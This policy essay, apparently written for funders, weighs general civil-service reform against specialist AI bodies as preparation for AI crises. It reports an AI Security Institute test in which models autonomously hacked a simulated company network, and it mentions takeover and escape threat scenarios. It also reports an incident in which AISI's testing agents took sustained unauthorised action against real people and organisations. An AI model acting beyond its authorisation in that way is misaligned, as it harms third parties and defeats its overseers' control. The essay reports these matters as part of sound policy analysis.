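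The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd also reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers had considered extreme.

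Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by contrast, found that most median forecasts for 2025 were fairly close to the results. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, forecasters expected a score of 40 percent and the best model got 40.7. But they underestimated performance on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points, which matters for anyone preparing for a cyber crisis. Forecasters may also be better at predicting one year ahead than two. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32 percent, and AI had reached 94 percent by September.

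High test scores may also take time to change society. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will start recursively improving itself within one or two years. He adds that AI might transform the world more slowly because much expertise has never been written down for a model to learn from, and because progress in many fields may depend on physical experiments, which take time however clever the planner is.

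A reasonable person could therefore expect a serious AI crisis within about three years, or think it more likely to be decades away. A crisis also need not coincide with transformative AI. Mass unemployment, for example, might come some time after AI can do the jobs.

### An illustration of lag and reversal

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the timing of a reform interacts with these estimates. Suppose that one AI crisis is coming and that, until it arrives, it has the same chance of arriving each year. Call this rate *h*. A reform takes *L* years to start working, after which a later government might reverse it, at a constant rate *d*.

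The reform helps only if the crisis holds off until the reform works, and then comes before anyone reverses it. The chance of the first is exp(−*hL*), which shrinks as the lag grows. Once the reform is working, the crisis and the reversal are in a race, and the chance that the crisis comes first is its share of their combined rate, *h*/(*h* + *d*). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the reform is working when the crisis comes:

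chance = *h*/(*h* + *d*) × exp(−*hL*)

Suppose the crisis is as likely to come within ten years as after. That makes *h* about 0.069 a year. If half of all such reforms are gone after eight years, *d* is about 0.087 a year. A reform that takes ten years then has a 50 percent chance of being ready in time and, if it is, a 44 percent chance of lasting until the crisis. Its overall chance of being in place when the crisis comes is therefore 22 percent.

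| Reform | Crisis median 3 years away | 10 years away | 25 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 10 years, half-life of 8 years | 7% | 22% | 18% |
| Takes 1 year, half-life of 8 years | 58% | 41% | 24% |
| Takes 10 years, half-life of 40 years | 9% | 40% | 47% |
| Takes 1 year, half-life of 40 years | 74% | 75% | 60% |

If the crisis is likely to come soon, the lag matters most. With a median of three years until the crisis, the ten-year reform is rarely ready in time, and making it more durable raises its chance of being in place only from 7 to 9 percent. It would have to help about eight times as much as the one-year reform to be equally valuable. With a median of ten years, it would have to help a little under twice as much.

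Long timelines don't make up for a reform being easy to reverse. If the median date of the crisis is 25 years away, the ten-year reform has time to start working in about three cases out of four. But with a half-life of eight years, it is reversed before the crisis in about three-quarters of those cases. Its chance of working when the crisis comes peaks at about 22 percent, when the median is about 12 years away, and falls after that. A funder who expects AI to arrive late should therefore worry less about speed and more about durability.

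The eight-year half-life is an informed guess. Two presidential terms last eight years, and the US Digital Service did its original work for a little over ten years before an executive order changed its purpose. Executive action can also remove officials' job protections, as with Schedule Policy/Career, a new category of federal jobs without the usual safeguards against dismissal. But some reforms last far longer. The Pendleton Act's exams and protections shaped federal hiring for more than a century.

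Faster reforms are often easier to reverse. A president can set up a new unit by order within months, and the next president can close it just as quickly. A law with support from both parties takes longer to pass but is harder to undo. Watney argues for building bipartisan support from the start, because if one party becomes closely identified with an idea, the other may come to oppose it for that reason.

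The model treats a reform as either working or not, but the Pendleton Act improved some offices decades before others. It also treats a reversal as permanent, although Britain's Government Digital Service lost its powers and later regained many of them. A funder who keeps paying to defend or rebuild a reform could therefore do better than the table suggests. The model also assumes a constant rate, but the danger could rise sharply as AI improves. Finally, the table shows only the chance that a reform is in place, not how much it would help.

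### The objection that the timelines don't match

In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes two dangers in AI development. A developer who moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, while one who moves too slowly may let someone less careful get there first. A reader of the post despaired of existing governments' ability to handle this and wondered whether new institutions, such as prediction markets and better voting systems, might help society make wiser decisions. The major drawback, in the reader's view, was that such ideas could take decades to grow from small experiments into something that influences national decisions, while advanced AI might come soon.

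In a reply, someone who appears to be Karnofsky agreed that this mismatch was a big problem, and added that it is very hard to find a reform that would improve all decision-making, or to predict a reform's long-run effects as circumstances change. The writer preferred to work out which specific measures would most reduce the largest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help governments adopt them.

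The reader had experimental institutions in mind. Reforms to hiring or purchasing have a much longer record, and some work much sooner, so the objection applies to them less strongly. It applies fully to the most ambitious general reform, in which a funder tries to rebuild the whole civil service. Estimates of the time until transformative AI have also shortened a great deal since 2022, which worsens any mismatch between that time and the time reform takes.

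The reader still thought slow reforms were worth supporting, in case advanced AI comes only in the second half of the century. The model only partly supports this idea. A slow reform that lasts for generations could be in place by then, but one that depends on a friendly government probably won't be.

### What if there is more than one crisis?

The model allows for only one crisis, but there may be many. The discovery of weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026 was arguably a mild one. If more follow, a reform that comes too late for the first crisis can still help with later ones.

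Suppose crises keep arriving at the rate that gives a three-year median wait for the first, or roughly one every four years. A reform that takes ten years to work would miss two or three of them, then be in place for two or three more, on average, before someone reversed it. That is much better than a 7 percent chance of helping with the first. With a 25-year median, three attempts at the same reform would be in place for only about one crisis between them, so recurrence strengthens the case for slow reforms most when AI is moving fast.

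This answer depends on the early crises being survivable. In the takeover that Christiano describes, people who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military, and civil-service reforms that took effect afterwards would come too late to help. A funder who worries mostly about takeover should therefore give little weight to reforms that will start working in the 2030s, while one who worries about repeated cyber attacks or waves of layoffs can reasonably give them more.

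### Which reforms take months?

Some useful changes take far less than ten years. The steamboat inspection service of 1852 had its first rules within three months. Within a year, an agency today could write emergency contracts in advance, list the systems it depends on, or let engineers screen applicants for engineering jobs.

The reform took months in one office, but spreading such a change across a government is slower. Two federal agencies first tried having specialists assess applicants in 2019. Congress did not pass a law pushing the rest of the government towards skills-based assessment until December 2024, at least five years later, and agencies then had to put it into practice.

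That suggests funding reform first in the offices that would matter most in a crisis, which is narrower than general reform in the usual sense. Faster hiring at a cyber agency and a state unemployment office might be in place in time, and could provide much of the benefit that reforming the whole civil service would bring in the first crisis. Winter and Bullock warn that even narrow preparations can be slow, because it takes years to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure ways to test models and design suitable legal powers.

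State governments may offer another way to move faster. North Carolina's legislature decided that the state's personnel system was no longer fit for purpose and asked the personnel director to propose a complete replacement, according to ChinaTalk's interview with Pahlka. Her Recoding America Fund has supported that work. She sees it as practice for larger opportunities and hopes that states will copy neighbours who get better results. State reform could directly help with a surge of unemployment claims, since states run those programmes, but it would do little about an AI system that had escaped its developer, which would mainly be a federal problem.

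### Could AI speed up reform?

AI might also shorten the time reform takes to pay off, because it could find redundant rules and draft shorter ones far faster than officials can. If AI progress brings the crisis closer, it should also improve the tools for reform.

But the slow part of most reforms is political. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ten-year reform takes two years of research and drafting, then eight years of persuading people and putting it into practice. If AI does the research and drafting instantly, the lag falls to eight years. With a median of three years until transformative AI, the chance that the reform is ready and still in place when it arrives rises from 7 to 11 percent. If AI also cut the other eight years to four, the chance would be about 29 percent.

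Halving the political part would be hard. Northcote and Trevelyan's report was short and its main idea was simple, but its supporters still needed 16 years. Pahlka tells ChinaTalk that legislators often write detailed rules because they can agree on those without agreeing on what a programme is for. One may want a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms, while another wants it to cut costs. An AI system could draft a shorter law for either goal, but the legislators would still have to choose between them.

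Implementation time could shrink more, because cheaper software should make new systems quicker to build. But Pahlka expects that government won't pay less for software for decades.

### Having plans ready when a crisis comes

The resistance that delays reform often weakens after a shock. The Crimean War helped bring about the first British civil-service exams, and Garfield's murder helped get the Pendleton Act passed. Watney adds that the United States created most of its modern defences against biological threats in the short period after the 2001 anthrax attacks. He worries that without prepared ideas, legislators will have only panic, symbolic laws and rules written by industry to choose from.

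HealthCare.gov is a good recent example. When the website failed, Pahlka was already in the White House trying to set up what became the US Digital Service. The failure created demand for the unit, and the government could set it up within a year because someone had already worked out what to build.

On this view, a funder can prepare a reform before the first crisis and leave its completion until afterward. It could pay people to draft the hiring rules, test them in one agency, estimate their cost and find supporters in both parties. This preparation costs much less than reforming a government, and it might keep its value for years if someone updates it. After the crisis, the reform could then take a year or two instead of ten.

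The funder could also hold some money in reserve. Karnofsky argues in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies* that even a funder whose median estimate puts transformative AI well under 20 years away shouldn't necessarily plan to spend everything within 20 years. This is partly because it may want extra money for a "crunch time", when transformative AI is close and it is much clearer what needs doing, and partly because AI might still arrive late. But a reserve is useful only if someone has prepared projects to spend it on and enough time remains for the spending to work.

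Shocks can also produce bad reforms. Public anger that leads legislators to pass a sensible hiring law might also lead them to pass one that gives a single official too much power, and in a hurry they may not read either closely. Having a tested draft ready makes a good law more likely, but politicians may still not choose it. Watney also points out that countries took 18 years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so even a very alarming demonstration of a technology doesn't always bring a quick response.

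## Would the same money do more in specialist AI bodies?

A funder who expects an AI crisis within a few years could support a public body that already works on AI rather than the civil service. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have one, and none took more than a few months to set up. These bodies can find dangers that an ordinary department would miss, but they depend on ordinary departments and private companies to act on what they find.

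### Three bodies with different strengths

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. According to its progress reports, between October 2023 and February 2024 it took on 23 researchers and started testing models before their release. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by 2025. It has no legal power over AI companies and tests their unreleased models through voluntary agreements.

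The American body, CAISI, was also founded in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a mandate closer to national security. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports that CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time employees and has received about $30 million since it began, compared with the more than $330 million Britain has committed to AISI. CAISI can't compel companies to cooperate either, and no law requires it to exist. A bill published by Bill Sponsor would establish it in law. Until Congress passes such a law, a president could close or repurpose CAISI as easily as the US Digital Service.

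The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, and by 2025 the office had more than 125 staff. It is part of the Commission, so it has no independent budget. It has by far the strongest legal powers of the three, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) concluded that European institutions had limited awareness of progress in the most advanced AI. A regulator with that weakness may fail to identify a dangerous model that it has the power to withdraw.

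### What one test found

AISI's test of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, is a good example of what a specialist AI body can deliver. The institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets AI models try to break into them. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, follows many good security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike in earlier ranges, the testers did not plant a way in.

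GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 in model use. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, typically taking about 43 hours and costing $429. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

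Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that during the test OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

The warning still matters because other developers may soon release similar models without safeguards. In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, criminals could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027.

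Civil-service reform would not have produced this finding. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from a security firm, and that the NCSC, Britain's cyber-security agency, reviewed the design. AISI also had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

Specialist bodies can also cause problems, though, and those that test dangerous models need ordinary operational discipline as much as any other part of government. During an earlier cyber test, AISI's agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and has since tightened the security of its testing systems.

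### Who acts on the warning?

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations that progress in AI had changed the risks they face. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice to technical staff as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours.

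To follow that advice, a hospital would first have to list every system that outsiders can reach and decide which ones could go offline. When a software supplier issued a fix, staff would have to install it the same day, check that it hadn't disrupted patient records, and be ready to reverse it. However good AISI's research is, the hospital can't do this in hours if a committee that meets once a fortnight has to approve every change.

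Many organisations start from a poor position. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) warned them to expect a wave of fixes for weaknesses that had built up over decades. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a hospital's payroll, but the hospital can't take that chance. Martin adds that, as of September, attacks had not risen in line with the record number of fixes.

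This is the best evidence that specialist bodies need competent administration around them, but only some of it supports civil-service reform. Many of the organisations at risk are private companies, and better government hiring won't fix the security flaws in their computers. Britain has also started to connect its specialists to the rest of government without a general reform. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a small coordination centre that is working out how departments can use advanced AI to defend themselves.

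The United States handled a similar warning less well. When Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in hacking ability in the spring of 2026, the White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an improvised meeting. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. A larger CAISI might have given officials more warning, but getting the model to the agency that needed it was mostly a matter of coordination.

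President Trump's answer to the coordination problem was the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force announced on 4 October 2026 and led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An intelligence chief is well placed to collect secret information about AI and get agencies to share it. But Clayton's office doesn't run hospitals, banks or unemployment offices, so it would still need other departments to act. It is also unclear how the task force will divide the work with CAISI, which *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, 2025) proposed as the lead agency for AI risks.

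CNAS proposed several measures that could help whoever is in charge, including regular exercises with AI companies, updated plans for responding to cyber attacks, and a formal review after each incident. These would improve the links between specialists and other agencies at a small fraction of the cost of reforming either.

### Is the ability to act rarer than the ability to write rules?

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) seems to support the case for general capacity. Its writers, most of them at Chinese universities and research institutes, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. They found relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards in 16 countries, but only seven did as well on the indicator that includes the capacity to implement policy.

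That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the second indicator also covers organisational structure, investment and willingness to govern. A country with excellent administrators and little interest in regulating AI could score badly on it. The paper also relies on public information up to the end of August 2026. Governments publish their standards but often not their emergency plans or staffing details, so the method probably makes rules easier to find than the ability to carry them out. The paper warns against treating the results as a ranking.

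Some of the narrower indicators are more informative. Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and seven for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders. Some governments may do these things in secret, but the pattern fits the British and American cases, where governments learned of a danger before they could respond to it.

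### Where the $84 million estimate comes from

Watney's figure of about $84 million a year for a fully working CAISI came from IFP, the think tank he co-founded, so his use of it isn't independent support.

IFP listed the tasks that the administration's AI plan gives CAISI and estimated how many people each would need. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for everyone and multiplied this by about 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which comes to roughly $350,000 a person. The four main areas of work add up to $52 million:

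| Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |

The other $32 million covers managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP calls the total "at least" $84 million in one place and "up to" $84 million in another, so it is best read as a rough figure.

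The computing budget is the part most likely to be too low. IFP's percentages imply about $5.7 million a year, enough for more than 30,000 typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. But AISI has found that models do better on tests when they have more computing power. The laboratory Watney wants for dangerous tasks could spend far more.

IFP also says that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. Testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so this figure isn't a fair measure of need, even though it makes $84 million look modest.

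CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, a third of it from a temporary loan, which leaves a gap of about $69 million a year. The White House has asked for $27 million for 2027, close to the $26 million IFP thinks a minimal version would need. Tech Jack Solutions reports that a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would authorize $100 million a year for three years, though Congress would still have to provide the money.

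### How does that compare with a general reform?

Making the federal government better at hiring or purchasing has no single price, but some earlier projects give a sense of scale. Congress gave the US Digital Service an extra $200 million in 2021, which would run a full CAISI for more than two years. The personnel office spent $231 million, nearly three years' worth, on a failed attempt to automate retirement paperwork, so general reform can cost more than CAISI and deliver nothing.

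A successful reform can also save much more money. Federal agencies spend over $100 billion a year on technology, so a purchasing reform that saved a tenth of 1 percent would more than cover CAISI's budget. That is a good reason for somebody to fund the reform, but the savings would be just as valuable if AI progress stopped tomorrow, so they are a weak reason for a funder worried about AI to choose it over CAISI.

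Taxpayers would pay the full cost of either CAISI or a hiring reform, while a philanthropist would fund the research, drafting and persuasion that might get Congress to act. That gives CAISI a clear advantage, because Congress can fund it with one line in a spending bill, whereas a hiring reform needs a new law and then years of work in dozens of agencies.

### What specialist bodies need from the rest of government

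CAISI still has to recruit under federal rules. The America First Policy Institute, which generally supports the Trump administration, reports that in 2025 ordinary federal salaries were capped at $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses. The median software engineer at a leading AI company earned more than $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. IFP accepts that CAISI would need to pay its senior researchers more than the normal limit, which some special hiring rules allow.

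Secret work adds further delays because staff need security clearances, and powerful computers approved for classified data are scarce. In 2025 the US military command for the Middle East bought 28 advanced AI chips for its classified network, and its chief data officer didn't know of anyone else in the Defense Department with so much capacity. Commercial data centres were installing the same chips by the tens of thousands. The Pentagon's budget rules also make software harder to buy, because they divide money into research, purchasing and maintenance, while a modern AI system needs all three at once.

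The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, could also become a bottleneck. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in the administration's AI plan involve the department, and predicts that it will struggle to carry them out.

Congress could solve some of these problems with exemptions. Until 2028, agencies can hire AI specialists without the usual ranking of candidates, and the America First Policy Institute suggests letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on flexible terms and pay. The Fed avoided many of the same rules through exemptions. They are a good answer for a body of 200 people, which weakens the claim that specialist bodies can't succeed without general reform, but they don't help the thousands of ordinary offices that have to act on a warning.

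### What the Vaccine Taskforce borrowed

Britain's experience with Covid-19 shows how fast a specialist body can work and how much it may depend on the rest of the state. The government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. In May, Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in new medicines, became its chair, reporting directly to the prime minister. By early December the taskforce had secured contracts for five vaccines, before anyone could be sure which would work. The first patient outside a trial received a dose on 8 December, less than eight months after the taskforce began.

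The taskforce itself contributed expert judgement about which vaccines to back and the freedom to place large orders early. Almost everything else came from existing institutions. The Treasury supplied billions of pounds, and civil servants in the business department handled much of the contracting. An experienced medicines regulator assessed the results, and the National Health Service helped run the trials and then gave the injections.

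The same government built another new organisation that year, NHS Test and Trace, with a budget of £37 billion over two years. In March 2021 a parliamentary committee found no clear evidence of how effective it had been. One likely reason for the difference is that a small team of experts can negotiate with a few vaccine companies, while tracing infections means reaching millions of households and getting them to cooperate, which is much harder without strong local services.

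AI crises will involve both kinds of work. Testing a model or negotiating with its developer is more like buying vaccines, and the British government said in 2023 that it had modelled its AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce. Patching the software in every hospital or paying millions of unemployment claims is more like contact tracing. So a funder could expect specialist bodies to do the first kind of work well but to need a lot of help with the second.

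### What may a private donor pay for?

A donor can't simply give CAISI the missing $69 million to hire staff. American law generally forbids outsiders from paying federal officials for their government work, and an agency needs permission from Congress to accept gifts. The Commerce Department has that permission, but it still can't use a gift to top up an official's salary.

Lending people is easier. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some non-profits can temporarily send staff to a federal agency and share the cost, so a donor could fund the organisation that lends them. IFP considers this useful but too piecemeal to sustain even a minimal CAISI. It also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation to accept private money for fellowships and partnerships at CAISI's parent agency. AI companies could also contribute to that foundation, which could create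 a conflict of interest because CAISI tests their products.

Britain already mixes public and outside money. In February 2026 AISI announced that new partners had brought its fund for alignment research to £27 million, enough for 60 projects. The fund pays researchers outside the institute, which raises fewer concerns than using outside money to pay the institute's own testers.

Donors have more freedom outside government, where they can fund policy research, the drafting of laws, training and independent testing organisations, although American private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying. Watney suggests building some technical institutions outside government and attaching them to it later if needed. Such an organisation could pay market salaries and start at once. It would have no right to see classified information or companies' unreleased models, so it would be most useful if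 officials had agreed in advance how they would work with it.

### Which should come first?

Supporters of specialist bodies can argue that the funding gap is small, the task is clear and the skills can't be improvised. Their case is strongest for loss of control, where the capability-planning pilot suggested that even a competent government would need special preparation. Shorter AI timelines also strengthen their case, because AISI was testing models within months of its launch, while a civil-service reform might take ten years.

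Supporters of general capacity can reply that governments have had several good warnings and responded slowly to most of them. American agencies, for instance, had known for years that they would have to replace their cryptography, and they would still have had to do that work after another report from AISI or CAISI. Every agency will also need staff, records and suppliers, whichever crisis comes first.

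Specialist AI bodies have the better claim to the next grant, at least in the United States, where the one meant to understand advanced AI has fewer than 30 permanent staff. That claim would weaken if Congress provided anything close to $84 million. A second team testing the same models would add less than the first, and a cyber agency or hospital system that couldn't act on the first team's results couldn't act on the second's either. At that point, a funder would probably do more good by paying to improve the offices that receive the warnings, starting with how fast they can install a security fix.

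## What has philanthropy achieved when it tried to make government work better?

Donors have funded efforts to improve government for more than a century, and in at least one case they helped change how the United States runs its finances. Most of their other projects are harder to judge, because donors have usually counted how many governments took part instead of measuring whether people got better services.

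### The national budget of 1921

Until 1921 the US government had no overall budget. Each agency sent its own request to a committee of Congress, and nobody had the job of comparing total spending with total revenue.

Private reformers started with cities. The New York Bureau of Municipal Research, supported by Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller, studied how city departments spent their funds and helped New York introduce a proper budget. One of its directors, Frederick Cleveland, later chaired a commission on efficiency for President Taft, which recommended a national budget in 1912. The plan threatened the power of leading committee chairmen, and Congress told agencies to keep submitting requests in the old way.

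In 1916 some of the same reformers helped set up the Institute for Government Research in Washington. Philanthropy Roundtable names the manufacturer Robert Brookings and J. P. Morgan among the institute's donors. According to the Brookings Institution, which grew out of the institute, it published books on the British, French and Canadian budget systems. Its director, William Willoughby, then helped the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee draft a bill. President Wilson vetoed the first version in 1920 because it let Congress dismiss the new chief auditor. President Harding signed a revised version in June 1921. The law created the office that prepares the president's budget and GAO, which a century later audited the student-aid form and DOGE's savings.

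Willoughby's surviving testimony to Congress is good evidence that the institute took part, but the evidence that the donors' money made the difference is weaker. Brookings is describing its own history, and Saturno (2023), in *Congress and the Establishment of a National Budget System*, argues that the act grew out of Congress's own long effort to control what agencies spent. The First World War had also made the problem urgent, as federal spending rose from about $2 billion in fiscal year 1917 to $18.5 billion in 1919. By the 1920 election both parties were calling for budget reform, according to Budget Counsel's *Public Laws*.

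So Congress would probably have passed some kind of budget law within a few years anyway. The institute may have helped it pass sooner or improved its design, and either would be worth a lot relative to the cost of a small research office. Much the same people had failed with a similar idea in 1912. They had a better chance in 1921 because the war had created demand for a plan they had already worked out.

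### Food benefits in California

Jennifer Pahlka founded the non-profit Code for America in 2009 to bring technologists into local government. In 2022 Code for America announced $100 million from two groups of donors to improve welfare services over seven years. MeriTalk reports that Code for America aimed to work with 15 states, reach 13 million people and unlock $30 billion in benefits.

Its best-known product is GetCalFresh, a website where Californians could apply for federal food benefits. The older online forms had more than 100 screens. Code for America's *Simplifying California’s Online Application for Food Benefits* says the site helped 6.2 million people get $12.8 billion between 2017 and 2025, and that the share of eligible Californians receiving food benefits rose from 66 percent in 2014 to 81 percent in 2022. But many of the people GetCalFresh helped would have applied through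 the older forms without it, and the pandemic increased both the need for food benefits and their size.

Two randomised trials give a better idea of what this kind of work can do. The first addressed a problem in Los Angeles County, where applicants had to speak to a caseworker, usually by phone, at a time the county chose without asking when they were free. In 2019 the county rejected a third of applications because of a missed interview, five times as many as it rejected because the applicant didn't qualify.

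Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, studied 65,000 people who applied through GetCalFresh. Everyone got the usual interview appointment, but a randomly chosen group also got a number they could call to do the interview whenever it suited them. This raised the share of applicants approved within five days from 14 to 28 percent, and about 62 more per 1,000 were approved within 30 days. After five months, the difference in how many had ever received benefits was only about 22 per 1,000, because some of the other applicants had reapplied or sorted out their cases.

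Applications jumped during the trial, at the end of 2020, because people didn't know whether pandemic unemployment benefits were about to expire. The phone line helped as much during the surge as before it. This is unusually direct evidence that a better process can keep working when demand rises suddenly, as it would at an unemployment office if AI caused mass layoffs. However, the county had also hired extra caseworkers for the pandemic, so the new process wasn't the only thing that helped it handle the surge. Two of the four researchers also worked for Code for America.

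The second trial was less encouraging. Code for America built an easier way for applicants in a large southern state to send in documents, and the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences tested it on 33,574 people. Nearly a third of those who got a link used it. Rejections for missing information fell by 1.1 percentage points, from 21.1 percent, but the share who received benefits barely changed. Some of the people who found the new tool easier may have learned sooner that they didn't qualify. Most applicants also got only two of the seven planned text messages because of a technical fault.

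Los Angeles changed a step in its process, whereas the southern state mostly added a better tool to an unchanged process. Two trials in different places can't prove that this difference explains the results, but they fit the Federation of American Scientists' complaint about good services inside broken institutions.

### Evidence-based budgets and certified cities

The Pew-MacArthur Results First Initiative tried to change how American states decide what to fund. From 2010 its staff taught officials to list their programmes, check the research on each, estimate costs and benefits, and use the results in the budget. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew and MacArthur Foundation Renew Partnership for Results First* (2016) puts the two foundations' total commitment at more than $30 million and reports that states had directed $152.1 million to programmes with good evidence, for an estimated return of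 $521.3 million.

That return of about $3.40 per dollar is an estimate rather than a measured result. If a state moves $1 million into a drug-treatment course that reduced crime elsewhere, the total includes the expected benefit even if the local version is badly run or legislators would have funded the course without help.

MacArthur left the initiative in 2019 and Pew left in March 2023. By then it had helped 27 states and 10 counties. Pew Charitable Trusts' *A real opportunity to expand smart budgeting* (2023) says that the success of evidence-based policymaking was well established and that other organisations would take over the tools. The number of those states still using the method a few years after the free help stopped would be better evidence of success.

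Bloomberg Philanthropies started What Works Cities in 2015 to help local governments use data. The foundation reports that 254 local governments had taken part and that participants received more than $84 million in training and assistance over six years, or about $330,000 each. Since 2017 the programme has also certified cities. Results for America's *Cities Transforming How Government Works* describes a certification standard with 43 criteria, and Results for America (2025) counted 104 certified cities by February of that year.

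A certificate shows that a city has good practices, such as evaluating its programmes. Residents care more about how quickly ambulances arrive, and a city can evaluate its ambulance service every year without making it faster. Well-run cities are also probably more likely to apply, so their good results may not be due to certification. Bloomberg later changed the standard to require progress on matters that affect residents, such as air quality. This is a better measure, but air quality may improve for reasons unrelated to the city's work, such as a factory closing.

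### What happened when the World Bank paid for reform?

Foreign aid provides a much larger sample, because development banks and aid agencies have paid for government reform in most poor and middle-income countries. In 2008 the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Public Sector Reform* reviewed the Bank's support between 1999 and 2006. It checked whether countries' scores improved in the areas where they had borrowed, and compared them with countries that hadn't borrowed for the same purpose:

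| Area of reform | Countries that improved, with loans | Countries that improved, without loans |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and financial management | 62% of 87 | 25% of 48 |
| Tax collection | 70% of 44 | 52% of 91 |
| Transparency and corruption | 53% of 93 | 40% of 42 |
| Civil service and administration | 42% of 71 | 33% of 64 |

(For transparency and corruption, the loans could be for any kind of public-sector reform.)

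Civil-service reform did worst. Fewer than half of the borrowers improved, and with so few countries, the nine-point gap between borrowers and other countries could easily be chance. Large improvements were rarer among borrowers (10 percent) than among other countries (16 percent).

The Bank's ratings of individual projects look much better. Of 238 public-sector projects that closed in this period, 74 percent were rated at least moderately satisfactory. But these ratings compare a project with its own stated objectives, according to guidance from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, so projects with modest goals can more easily score well. High ratings are also normal at the Bank, where a more recent review by the group found that 83 to 84 percent of projects of every kind were rated this well in fiscal years 2020 to 2023. *What Factors Predict How Public Sector Projects Perform?*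 (2014) measures success with the same ratings, so it has the same limitation.

The country scores are a tougher test, but they have problems too. Bank staff assign them, although the evaluators found little sign that lending pushed a country's score up. More importantly, governments that already want to reform are more likely to ask for loans. In Europe and Central Asia, 90 percent of borrowers improved their overall governance scores, but so did 86 percent of non-borrowers. The evaluators think this is because many countries there were reforming their governments to join the European Union.

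Civil-service reform was hard for several reasons. A finance minister usually wants better control of the budget, but few politicians want to dismiss public employees or lose the power to hand out jobs. The World Bank often pushed for job cuts and pay changes that no government could realistically make, and it studied civil services less than a quarter as often as financial systems. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of World Bank Support for Public Sector Reform* reports some success where the Bank concentrated on merit-based hiring and promotion instead. In Bangladesh, the Bank paid for preparatory work on civil-service reform while the government had no interest in it, and that work became useful when a more willing government took power.

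The United States and Britain are far richer than most of the countries in the review, and their civil services start from a much higher level, but one finding probably still applies to them. Among countries that borrowed for any public-sector reform, 81 percent of middle-income countries improved, compared with 69 percent of poorer ones. The evaluators suspect that middle-income governments chose reforms they wanted, while poorer governments more often had to accept the donors' list. An American foundation has no loan to withhold, so it needs willing officials even more than the World Bank does.

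### Copying the form of a good institution

In 1990 Bolivia passed a modern financial-management law under strong pressure from the World Bank and other donors. The law required every agency to write an annual operating plan. Agencies wrote the plans, then ignored them when deciding what to do and how to spend their money.

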